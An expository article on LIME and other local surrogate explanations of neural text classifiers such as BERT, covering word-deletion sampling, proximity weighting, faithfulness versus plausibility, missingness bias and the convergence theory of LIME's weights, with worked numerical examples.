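# Local surrogate explanations of neural text classifiers

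## What a local surrogate explanation is

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. A neural classifier returns a label and a probability but no reasons. A local surrogate explanation gives something like reasons for a single prediction. Software makes many altered copies of the text, records how the classifier scores each copy, and fits a small, readable model, called the surrogate, to the scores. The surrogate usually has one weight per word, and its user reads a large positive weight as a sign that the word pushed the classifier towards its answer.

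The best-known local surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Knab, Marton and colleagues, who surveyed LIME's variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the original by January 2025. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), LIME remains popular even though repeated runs can give different results.

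### What a neural text classifier computes

Many classifiers start from BERT, a pretrained language network that developers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes its parts. The network cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers learned in training, and adds numbers that encode the token's position. The embeddings pass through 12 layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from the whole text, so the word "bank" gets different vectors in sentences about rivers and savings. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

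Ahead of the text stands a special marker token, and its vector in the last layer represents the text as a whole. A final component, the classifier head, multiplies this vector by a table of weights and produces one number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

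Here z₁ to z_K are the logits of the K classes. In a worked example from an earlier draft of the same textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), the six logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become probabilities of about 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The ratio of any two probabilities depends only on their two logits, because the denominators cancel. The logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, is the difference between the logits. The fifth class's logit exceeds the fourth's by 3.2 − 1.2 = 2, so the fifth class is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

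Networks of this kind are small by current standards but still in use. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that, across four datasets, BERT and two related models outperformed prompted large language models when cost and delay counted alongside accuracy. *NeoMME* (2026) reviews newer models in the family, which accept longer texts and cover more languages.

### Why the parameters do not explain a prediction

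Anyone with a copy of BERT can inspect its roughly 100 million parameters. For some older classifiers, inspecting the parameters is enough to see how much each feature of a text contributed to a prediction. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentiment classifier with six hand-designed features. One feature counts the positive words in a review and has a weight of 2.5, and another counts the negative words and has a weight of −5.0. In a sample review with three positive and two negative words, these features contribute +7.5 and −10. The other features and a constant bring the total to 0.833, which corresponds to a 70% probability that the review is positive.

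BERT has no list of weights like the six-feature classifier's, and none of its parameters stands for the effect of "hokey" on the class "negative". The same parameters process every text, and by the last layer each vector mixes information from all the words. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the opacity of language models to their size, training data and complex architecture. Anthropic's interpretability team writes of modern large language models, on the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". A surrogate avoids this problem by giving the user a list of weights that need only hold for one text and its close variants.

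### The four steps and the general objective

Take the text "The movie was bad" and a classifier that labels it negative. The explanation program proceeds as follows.

1. It makes variants of the text, for instance by deleting words. For each variant it stores a mask, a row of ones and zeros that records which words remain. The mask (0, 1, 0, 1) stands for "movie bad".
2. It runs the classifier on every variant and notes the probability of the class "negative".
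3. It gives each variant a proximity weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
4. It fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's scores from the masks. Errors on variants with large proximity weights cost more.

The scored variants form the neighbourhood. If the surrogate is linear, its output is the sum of one weight for each word the mask keeps, usually plus a constant. The weight of "bad" is then how much that output rises when "bad" is present.

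Ribeiro and colleagues put the procedure into one general formula:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The symbol x stands for the text and ξ(x) for its explanation. G is the family of models simple enough for a person to read, such as linear models or short decision trees, and g is one member of it. The classifier is f; in this formula f returns the probability of a single class, and a user who wants to know about several classes runs the procedure once for each. The function πₓ supplies the proximity weights. L is the loss, a measure of how badly g reproduces f near x. The usual choice is the weighted squared error

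L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

where the sum runs over all the variants z in the neighbourhood and z′ is the mask of z. Finally, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For a linear model it can be the number of weights that differ from zero, and for a decision tree the depth of the tree.

Without Ω, the surrogate that minimizes the objective would often have a weight on every word of a long document, which is too many for anyone to take in. A severe penalty leaves only two or three words and worsens the fit. The formula does not specify G, L, πₓ or how severe the penalty should be, and LIME is one set of choices for them. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, complain that people often mistake LIME for the whole family, and they recommend that users assemble a surrogate from parts that suit their task.

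### Interpretable features

The surrogate and the classifier receive different inputs. BERT computes with embeddings, and a weight on the 412th number of an embedding would mean nothing to a user. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore have the surrogate use features that a person can understand, whatever the classifier uses. For text, the standard interpretable feature is whether a word is present or absent, and a mask records this as a 1 or 0 for each word. The program needs a rule that turns each mask back into a text the classifier can process, such as "delete every word marked 0". Sokol and colleagues credit LIME with adding this layer of interpretable features to the older idea of a surrogate, and the layer makes the idea usable for text and images.

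Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, object that a model with binary inputs cannot, strictly speaking, approximate a function with continuous inputs, because the two have different domains. The surrogate avoids this problem because it approximates a combined function, which takes a mask, applies the deletion rule and then applies the classifier. It therefore describes the classifier only in combination with the deletion rule. If the rule changes, for example from deleting a word to replacing it with a placeholder, the combined function changes too, and the weights may change even though the classifier is the same.

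A surrogate's features also cannot express some of the classifier's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro. No patch of the picture is responsible for the label, so a surrogate that switches patches on and off cannot explain it. Similarly, a surrogate whose only features are the words present has difficulty explaining a text classifier that responds to word order.

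### Why the explanation is local

A neural classifier is far too irregular for a short list of weights to reproduce over all possible texts, but a linear model may approximate it well enough near one text, much as a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. The surrogate is called "local" because it is restricted to texts near that one.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter globally but not locally, or locally but not globally. Softmax alone can produce this effect. Suppose the word "great" always adds 1 to the log-odds of "positive" in a two-class sentiment classifier. In an enthusiastic review with log-odds of 5, deleting "great" lowers the probability of "positive" from 99.3% to 98.2%. In a lukewarm review with log-odds of 0.5, the same deletion lowers it from 62% to 38% and reverses the label. A surrogate fitted to probabilities would give "great" a small weight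 in the first review and a large one in the second. Both weights would be correct, but neither measures how important the word is across the whole collection.

Han and colleagues formalised this dependence on locality. They proved that for any surrogate that fits well on one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its largest error is at least as great as the largest error, over all inputs, of the best model in G. They prove this by choosing an input on which the surrogate does badly and building a neighbourhood that contains it. The theorem is uninformative only when the classifier itself belongs to G, in which case no one needs a surrogate. So a prediction has no "best" explanation until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

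### Local fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Three standards for judging an explanation are easy to confuse.

Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's in the neighbourhood. A program can calculate it from the errors of the fit. The result overstates fidelity if it comes from the same variants used for fitting, and Han and colleagues knew of no LIME implementation that held out variants for testing.

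An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the prediction actually depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process and treat it as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Researchers can't observe the reasoning process directly, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

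Plausibility is how closely an explanation agrees with the reasons a person would give. Researchers often measure it by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators marked, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes.

Writers on surrogates often assume that a surrogate that matches the classifier's predictions also reflects its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the premise that would justify this step, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This premise can fail. Suppose that every variant either keeps both of two neighbouring words or drops both. A surrogate that puts all the weight on the first word then fits exactly as well as one that puts it all on the second, even if the classifier responds to only one of them. *LIME-LLM* (2026) raises the further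 problem that fragmentary variants such as "movie bad" are unlike the natural text on which the classifier was trained, which makes its scores on them unreliable. A surrogate can closely reproduce those scores and still poorly describe how the classifier treats ordinary sentences.

An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, as an example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier than a neural network, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with religion. These words are absurd evidence of the post's subject, but the explanation probably described the classifier correctly, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training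 examples and 99% of those belonged to the class "Atheism". A user who judged explanations by plausibility would have rejected this one and kept trusting the classifier. Accepting a plausible but unfaithful explanation can do more harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that misrepresents how the model arrived at it.

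### The choices that decide the result

Two other kinds of explanation resemble surrogates. A gradient score measures how fast the classifier's output changes under an infinitesimal change to the input. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, treat this change as a perturbation of vanishing size. Gradient scores require access to the inside of the network. A counterfactual search looks for a small change to the text that makes the classifier switch its label, and returns the changed text instead of a set of weights.

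A surrogate explanation depends first on the neighbourhood, which is the set of text variants the program makes and the weight it gives each one. Han and colleagues showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and several gradient scores, all fit a linear model to the classifier and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. Two of these methods can therefore give different explanations of the same prediction without either containing a mistake.

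The developer's second choice is how to constrain the fit. The developer can cap the number of words with non-zero weights, or require the weights to add up to the difference between two of the classifier's scores, as in methods based on Shapley values (a game-theory rule for dividing a total among its contributors). Each constraint excludes some surrogates that would otherwise have been chosen, which changes the words the user sees.

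The third choice is which question to answer with the weights. Sokol and colleagues distinguish "Why class A?" from "Why class A and not B?", and the answers can differ sharply when there are more than two classes. Jurafsky and Martin give a three-class sentiment model in which an exclamation mark has a weight of 3.5 for "positive", 3.1 for "negative" and −5.3 for "neutral". The mark is strong evidence for "positive" over "neutral", but almost no evidence for "positive" over "negative".

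## Making variants by deleting words

The simplest way to make variants of a text is to delete some of its words at random, as LIME does. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) describe the exact procedure, following the default version of LIME's software as of October 2020.

### The algorithm and its defaults

Write d for the number of distinct words in the text. The program repeats four steps.

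1. It draws a number s between 1 and d, with every value equally likely.
2. It picks s of the d distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each.
3. It runs the classifier on what remains and records the score, meaning the probability of the class in question.
4. It computes a proximity weight, which depends only on s and d.

By default the neighbourhood holds 5,000 texts. Take the review "good plot, good cast, bad ending", which has five distinct words. If s is 2 and the program picks "good" and "ending", the variant is "plot, cast, bad". This removes three words, because "good" occurs twice. With the words in the order good, plot, cast, bad, ending, the mask is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0).

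The program then fits the surrogate by weighted ridge regression, which finds the weights β that minimise

Σ πᵢ · (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

Here yᵢ is the classifier's score for variant i, πᵢ its proximity weight and zᵢ its mask, with an extra 1 for the constant. The last term, the sum of the squared weights times a penalty λ (1 by default), shrinks the weights towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the default penalty has almost no effect, because the first term grows with the number of variants and the last only with the number of words. With 5,000 variants of a text of a few dozen words, they could therefore set λ to zero in their analysis. The program usually also keeps only the K most important words, where K is ten by default.

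According to its documentation, the LIME software library makes the original text the first row of the neighbourhood. This is the only row with no words missing, since s is never zero, so the classifier's score for the text being explained is one data point in 5,000. The library splits the text at every character other than a letter, digit or underscore, which turns "isn't" into "isn" and "t". By default, it also treats all occurrences of a word as a single feature, so it can't distinguish the first "not" in "not bad but not good" from the second. Another setting makes each position a separate feature, but according to the documentation, users should choose it only if the classifier uses word order. BERT uses word order, so by this advice the default is wrong for BERT.

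### How local the neighbourhood is

LIME measures how far a variant lies from the original by the cosine distance between their masks, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The original's mask consists of d ones and the variant's has d − s ones, so the cosine is √(1 − s/d). The proximity weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν is the bandwidth. The code multiplies the distance by 100, so its default bandwidth of 25 corresponds to ν = 0.25 in the formula. Ribeiro and colleagues originally wrote the formula without the factor 2, and anyone who copies their version with ν = 0.25 gets weights that fall faster: 0.25 instead of 0.50 for a variant with half its words gone.

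| Share of distinct words deleted | ν = 0.1 | ν = 0.25 (default) | ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 75% | below 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 90% | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

The formula does not depend on which words are missing. In the review "not a good film", deleting "a" and deleting "not" produce variants with the same proximity weight, although deleting "not" reverses the meaning.

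Because s is uniform between 1 and d, the average variant loses slightly more than half of the text's distinct words. The proximity weights reduce this average, but for a text of 20 distinct words and the default bandwidth it is still 31%, or about six words. Variants that lack only one or two words supply about a fifth of the total weight, and so do variants that lack ten or more. Few 20-word sentences still make sense without six of their words. LIME's surrogate is therefore only loosely local, because it describes how the classifier responds when roughly a third of the text is deleted.

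A smaller bandwidth would make the fit more local, but fewer variants would have enough weight to affect it. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose ν, and the choice can determine whether a word's weight is positive or negative. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative weight at ν of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The documentation of ELI5, another library with its own version of LIME, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give "opposite explanations". ELI5 is even less local by default, since it uses the cosine itself as the proximity weight, which is still 0.71 with half the words deleted and 0.32 with nine tenths deleted. But it also lets the user cap the number of words deleted, which keeps all the variants close to the original. Its documentation suggests that this can be more efficient than generating distant variants and adjusting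 their weights.

### The two-word example

The whole neighbourhood of a two-word text is small enough to show. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "not bad" and its variants the following probabilities of being "positive".

| Text | Mask (not, bad) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | (1, 1) | 0.9 |
| "not" | (1, 0) | 0.4 |
| "bad" | (0, 1) | 0.1 |
| empty text | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

With all four texts weighted equally and no penalty, the fitted linear surrogate has a weight of +0.35 for "not", a weight of +0.05 for "bad" and a constant of 0.275. Its R², the share of the variation in the scores that it reproduces, is about 0.38.

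Each weight is the average of a word's effect with and without the other word. Adding "not" raises the score by 0.8 when "bad" is present and lowers it by 0.1 when "bad" is absent, so its weight is +0.35. Adding "bad" raises the score by 0.5 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent, so its weight is +0.05. Both effects of "bad" are large but nearly cancel, so a user who sees +0.05 may wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the word. The surrogate cannot represent how one word's effect depends on the other, and it is off by 0.225 on all four scores. For the text it is supposed to explain, it gives 0.675 instead of 0.9.

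If we fit again without the empty text, the weights become +0.8 for "not" and +0.5 for "bad", with a constant of −0.4. The weight for "not" is now the difference between the scores of "not bad" and "bad" (0.9 − 0.1), and the weight for "bad" is the difference between "not bad" and "not" (0.9 − 0.4). Each weight is therefore the amount the score falls when that word alone is deleted from the full text. The positive weight for "bad" is correct for this text, odd as it looks, because "not bad" is praise and "not" alone expresses little sentiment. R² is now 1, but only because a constant and two weights can always match these three scores exactly. The surrogate fails badly on the empty text, for which it predicts a probability of −0.4.

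Both surrogates are correct fits to their neighbourhoods. The weight of "bad" differs tenfold between them because of the score of a single text, the empty one, which has no correct score. If the classifier had given the empty text 0.7 instead of 0.5, the weight of "bad" would have been −0.05 in the first fit and still +0.5 in the second. Changing the bandwidth can also flip signs, because it changes how much the nearly empty variants count.

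Adding a third feature for the pair "not bad" would let the surrogate match all four scores, with a constant of 0.5 and weights of −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and +0.9 for the pair. ELI5 includes pairs of neighbouring words by default. However, a text of 20 words has 190 possible pairs, and each pair the surrogate uses makes the explanation harder to read.

LIME itself would not give either of these results on "not bad". About half of its variants would be copies of the empty text, each with a proximity weight of 0.0003, and the full text would appear only once.

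### Scores on unnatural text

Random deletion produces text that nobody would write. A sample variant in the ELI5 documentation reduces the first sentence of a message about kidney stones to "As my kidney , isn' any can". The surrogate is trained almost entirely on such fragments, although the classifier was never trained on them.

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, describe a hypothetical classifier that identifies the sentiment of every natural sentence correctly but gives the opposite answer whenever a text has no verb. For "The food was nice", every variant without "was" gets the wrong label. The surrogate would then give "was" a large weight, even though the verb has no such role in any sentence the classifier will receive in use.

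They also measured how far deletion moves a text. They made two versions of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, one missing a random sentence and the other missing the same number of words at random. They then compared the vectors that BERT computed for the whole texts, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement that turns one cloud of points into another. The distance from the original passages was 8.6 for those missing scattered words and 4.1 for those missing a sentence. In a second experiment, they trained a simple classifier to tell altered texts from intact ones by their vectors. For most of the language models they tried, it did little better than guessing when a sentence was missing, but much better when five words were missing. These experiments show that word deletion takes a text into unusual regions of BERT's representation space, but not that the scores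 there are wrong.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) compared a BERT classifier's accuracy on intact texts with its accuracy on texts missing a single word and on LIME's variants, which were missing half their words on average.

| Task | Accuracy on intact texts | Loss with one word deleted | Loss with LIME's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 87.8% | 3.5 points | 16.4 points |
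| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 90.9% | 4.9 points | 25.7 points |
| Questions about a passage | 69.1% | 1.1 points | 17.9 points |

A loss of 16 to 26 points is large, but unnatural text is only one possible cause. Deleting half the words often removes the ones that carried the answer, and then even a perfect classifier would have to guess. Surrogate methods rely on this kind of change. The losses from deleting one word are easier to interpret and show that classifiers still perform well when a single word is missing.

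In particular, deletion may push predictions towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In their clearest example, an image classifier finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan turn black and the tumour remains visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on intact and altered inputs, and they find that it is strongly related to the share of the input that is missing.

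Such a drift shifts every weight in a linear surrogate by the same amount. Suppose a classifier tends to label fragments negative, so that its score for "positive" falls by 0.02 with each missing word, whichever word it is. Every weight is then 0.02 too high. The ranking of the words from most positive to most negative stays the same, but a word whose real effect is −0.01 gets a weight of +0.01.

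Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy that takes little compute. Without changing the classifier, they add a linear correction to its logits, trained so that the corrected prediction on an altered input matches the classifier's own prediction on the intact one. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, tables and exam questions, often by more than retraining the whole classifier did. This training target is questionable for explanations, though, because it treats every change of label as an error, and deleting a decisive word should change the label. The surrogate also describes the corrected classifier, while users receive predictions from the uncorrected one unless its developers deploy the correction too.

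Rychener and colleagues built an explainer that deletes whole sentences instead of words, starting with the variants that are missing the fewest sentences. They tested it on passages in which one sentence contained the answer to a question. With 10 variants per passage, its choice of sentence scored 88.6 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for LIME with 10 variants and 58.0 with 100. The test favours a method that works with sentences, and 100 variants are far fewer than LIME's default. Sentence deletion also doesn't show which word in the sentence mattered, and the researchers suggest that word deletion may be preferable for texts as short as tweets.

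### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Deleting a word also shifts the position of every later word, which matters to a classifier that uses word order. A program can avoid this by replacing the word with a placeholder. LIME does so with the string "UNKWORDZ" when the user makes each position a separate feature. BERT's vocabulary doesn't include that string, so BERT would receive several meaningless word pieces in place of each removed word.

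BERT's special mask token is a better placeholder, because BERT was pretrained to predict words hidden behind it. The ferret library, which explains classifiers of this type, uses the mask token by default when it runs LIME. The token is still unusual input for the finished classifier, because the labelled examples used in its later training normally don't contain it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) describes a third technique alongside deletion and mask tokens, which leaves the text unchanged and sets the network's attention to zero for the words that would otherwise be removed. This requires access to the inside of the classifier, which LIME otherwise doesn't need.

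Models that never learned to fill gaps may handle a placeholder worse than a deletion. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma, a small language model that predicts the next word. They altered the most important words in film-review sentences, as ranked by several explanation methods, and counted an altered sentence as abnormal if the model rated it less likely than 99% of the original ones. For the general-purpose version, between 20% and 81% of the sentences were abnormal after deletion, depending on the ranking, and between 93% and almost 100% were abnormal after replacement with a mask or "unknown word" token. For the version trained further on film reviews, at most 2.3% were abnormal with either method. The classifier therefore affects how much unnatural variants matter and which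 kind is worse, and a user can run the same check before choosing between deletion and replacement.

### Short texts and absent words

A text with d distinct words has 2ᵈ − 1 variants, counting the empty one. "The movie was bad" has 15 and a text of twelve distinct words has 4,095, so with its default of 5,000 samples, LIME must score some variants repeatedly for any text up to that length. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, object that short texts yield too few different variants for a useful analysis. However, scoring all 15 variants of a four-word text reveals everything that deletion can show about it, with no sampling error. The main limitation is that those 15 scores reveal little about how the classifier treats other short sentences. Long texts have too many variants for a program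 to score more than a tiny fraction of them. The passages that Rychener and colleagues used average 138 words, which gives about 3 × 10⁴¹ variants.

Deletion also can't reveal the effect of a word that isn't in the text. Suppose a classifier sorts help desk messages and marks one as not urgent because it contains no word like "today" or "immediately". None of the message's variants contains such a word either, so the surrogate can only attribute the result to words that are present. Cai and colleagues call the weights of words from outside the text extrinsic attributions. To obtain them, a method has to put new words into the text, as methods that edit or generate variants do.

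### The case for deletion

Deleting words takes little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained predictions of a random forest, an older type of classifier, on an ordinary laptop with 5,000 variants in under three seconds. Explaining a neural network takes longer, but nearly all of that time is spent running the classifier, not making the variants. Deletion also needs no second model. Cai and colleagues warn that a method that relies on a neural text generator explains one black box with another, possibly more complicated one. With deletion, anyone can read the variants and see exactly which words the program removed.

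The last advantage of deletion is that it isolates the effect of a single word. If two variants differ only in whether they contain "hot", the difference between their scores is due to removing "hot". If a language model fills the gap instead, it may put the same word back, and the word then appears to have no effect, however much the classifier depends on it. Pham and colleagues found that BERT guessed a missing word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

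Deleting one word at a time reduces the classifier's accuracy very little, but it misses the importance of words that can stand in for each other. If a review calls a film both "great" and "superb", the score may barely change when either word is deleted, so both look unimportant. Only variants that lack both words show how much the prediction depends on them. A cap on deletions, such as ELI5 offers, is a reasonable compromise because it allows variants with several words missing but excludes the nearly empty ones, whose scores are the least meaningful.

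## What the weights converge to, and why runs disagree

LIME draws its variants at random, so two runs on the same text and classifier return different weights. As the number of variants grows, the weights settle on fixed values, which Mardaoui and Garreau worked out for LIME's text version. Their formulas can be used to separate noise, which more variants reduce, from distortions that remain however many variants LIME draws.

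### The limit of the fit

With the penalty set to zero, the surrogate's weights have an explicit formula:

β̂ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Z has one row per variant, containing the variant's mask and a 1 for the constant. W has the proximity weights on its diagonal, and y lists the classifier's scores. Dividing ZᵀWZ and ZᵀWy by n, the number of variants, turns their entries into averages. Each entry of ZᵀWZ/n is the sum of the proximity weights of all variants, of those that keep a given word, or of those that keep two given words, divided by n in every case. The entries of ZᵀWy/n are averages of proximity weight times score.

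By the law of large numbers, both sets of averages approach their expected values, which Mardaoui and Garreau call Σ and Γ, so the weights approach β = Σ⁻¹Γ. Because LIME's sampling treats all words alike, Σ contains only three different numbers, and its inverse has a closed form. For a long text and a very large bandwidth, the three numbers are about 1, 1/2 and 1/3, because every variant gets nearly full weight, about half the variants keep a given word, and about a third keep both words of a given pair. If words were deleted independently, only a quarter would keep both. The share is higher because the number of deletions varies so much that some variants keep almost everything and others almost nothing.

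### How many variants the fit needs

Mardaoui and Garreau also proved how many variants are enough. The weights lie within a distance ε of their limit, with probability at least 1 − η, if n is at least a constant times

max{M²d⁹e^(10/ν²), Md⁵e^(5/ν²)} · log(8d/η) / ε²

Here d is the number of distinct words, ν is the bandwidth, and M is the largest score the classifier can give, which is 1 for a probability. For a text of 30 distinct words at the default bandwidth, with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the full statement, with its constants, requires more than 10⁹⁵ variants, while LIME draws 5,000.

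The bound is so large because the proof uses worst-case estimates at several steps. One step replaces every proximity weight with its smallest possible value, about 0.0003 at the default bandwidth, although most variants have far larger weights. Another keeps only one term of a sum of d terms, which Mardaoui and Garreau suspect makes the bound too large by a factor of d. In their experiments, the weights matched the theory about as well for a review with 52 distinct words as for one with 29.

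Ordinary regression theory gives a more realistic figure. For a long text at the default bandwidth, the standard error of a weight is roughly r·√(8/n), where n is the number of variants and r is the typical size of the surrogate's errors. If r is 0.2, the standard error is about 0.08 with 50 variants, 0.008 with 5,000 and 0.002 with 100,000. With 5,000 variants, the 30 weights together typically lie about 0.04 from their limit, well within the distance of 0.1 for which the theorem requires 10⁹⁵ variants.

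With the default 5,000 variants, a word with a weight of 0.3 will stay near the top of the list in every run. Two words whose weights differ by 0.01 can easily change places, so the lower ranks are much less reliable. Halving the noise takes four times as many variants. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but only by repeating the same random errors.

### Adding explanations together

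Σ depends on the text's length and the bandwidth, but not on the classifier. The classifier's scores enter only through the averages in Γ, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so explanations are linear. The explanation of f + g is the explanation of f plus the explanation of g. Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed this for the sum of two random forests, up to sampling noise.

Linearity makes some complicated classifiers easier to analyse. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. The same holds for an ensemble that averages the probabilities of several BERT classifiers. It does not hold for the parts of a single network, because the layers and the softmax function combine their inputs non-linearly. Linearity also lets a user subtract the explanation of one class from that of another, which helps answer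 "why P rather than Q?".

### The wide-bandwidth formula

When the bandwidth is very large and the text is long, the limit simplifies to

weight of word j ≈ 3 · (Aⱼ − Ā)

where Aⱼ is the classifier's mean score over the variants that keep word j, and Ā is the average of these means over all the words. A word therefore gets a large weight if variants that contain it score higher than variants that contain a typical other word. Mardaoui and Garreau leave out the factor 3 in their main text, but their appendix includes it.

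A classifier that returns 1 if "refund" is present and 0 otherwise shows why the factor of 3 is needed. Its mean score is 1 over variants that keep "refund" and about 2/3 over variants that keep some other given word, because a variant that keeps one word also keeps a second one about two thirds of the time. The difference is about 1/3, so multiplying by 3 gives "refund" its correct weight of 1.

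The formula omits terms of size 1/d, so it misses a small shift common to all words, such as the one missingness bias can cause.

### When several words act together

Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a variant contains all of p given words and 0 otherwise. In the wide-bandwidth limit, the weight of each of these words exceeds that of an irrelevant word by about

6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

and the irrelevant words have weights close to zero. The exact formulas give the corresponding values for smaller bandwidths. For long texts they are approximately as follows.

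| Number of words required | ν = 0.1 | ν = 0.25 (default) | Very large ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Deleting any one of the required words from the full text lowers the score from 1 to 0. But when p is 2 or more, the weights are below 1, because many variants already lack another required word, and deleting this one from them doesn't change the score. With five required words and a very large bandwidth, each has a weight of only 0.14. A user might conclude that each word has only a minor influence, although the prediction depends completely on each of them.

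Together with linearity, the formula covers more complicated rules. Mardaoui and Garreau tested a classifier that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". If each word stands for 1 when present and 0 when absent, the score is

food + about · everything − food · about · everything

At a very large bandwidth, "food" gets 1 from the first term and −0.3 from the last, for a total of 0.7. The other two words each get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. At the default bandwidth, the three weights are about 0.57, 0.2 and 0.2. In 100 runs with the default settings on a restaurant review of 35 distinct words, LIME's weights agreed well with the theoretical values.

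Deleting one word at a time would miss all three words, because the score stays at 1 when only one of them is removed. LIME finds all three and correctly ranks "food", which can trigger the label by itself, above the other two.

The same method shows how the two fits in the two-word example are related. Suppose "not bad" occurs in a long review whose other words have no effect. At a very large bandwidth, the weight of "bad" is its own effect of −0.4 plus half of the pair's effect of +0.9, which equals +0.05, as in the fit to all four texts. At the default bandwidth, the share of the pair's effect rises to 63% and the weight to +0.17. As the bandwidth shrinks, the weight approaches +0.5, as in the fit without the empty text.

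### A linear classifier on TF-IDF features

Many older text classifiers represent a document by TF-IDF values. The value for a word is its number of occurrences times a measure of its rarity in the collection, and the software then rescales all the values so that the vector has length 1. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a coefficient and adds up the results. For such a classifier, Mardaoui and Garreau found that

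weight of a word ≈ 1.36 · coefficient · TF-IDF value

A word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the classifier's score, but LIME gives it a weight of about 0.82. The weight is larger because when LIME removes other words, the TF-IDF values of the remaining words rise to keep the vector's length at 1. This increases every word's weight by the same factor, so the ranking is still correct.

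The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, a long text and no word that dominates the vector. Its formula still matched LIME's results at the default bandwidth on a review of 29 distinct words, but it overestimated the weights at a bandwidth of ν = 0.05. Mardaoui and Garreau attribute this mainly to the large-bandwidth assumption, but say the penalty may also matter because it is not negligible when the proximity weights are tiny.

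### What the theory leaves open

The proof of convergence only requires that scores be bounded, so it applies to BERT as well as to TF-IDF classifiers. The simple expressions for the weights are harder to extend to neural networks. Any classifier's scores on the variants of one text can be broken down into effects of single words, pairs, triples and so on, and the table above shows how much of each joint effect LIME assigns to each word involved. But a text of 30 distinct words has about a billion such combinations, which is too many to list for a neural network.

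The analysis also leaves out the step in which LIME keeps only the K most important words. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove that a word the classifier never uses gets a weight of exactly zero, although this does hold for LIME on tabular data.

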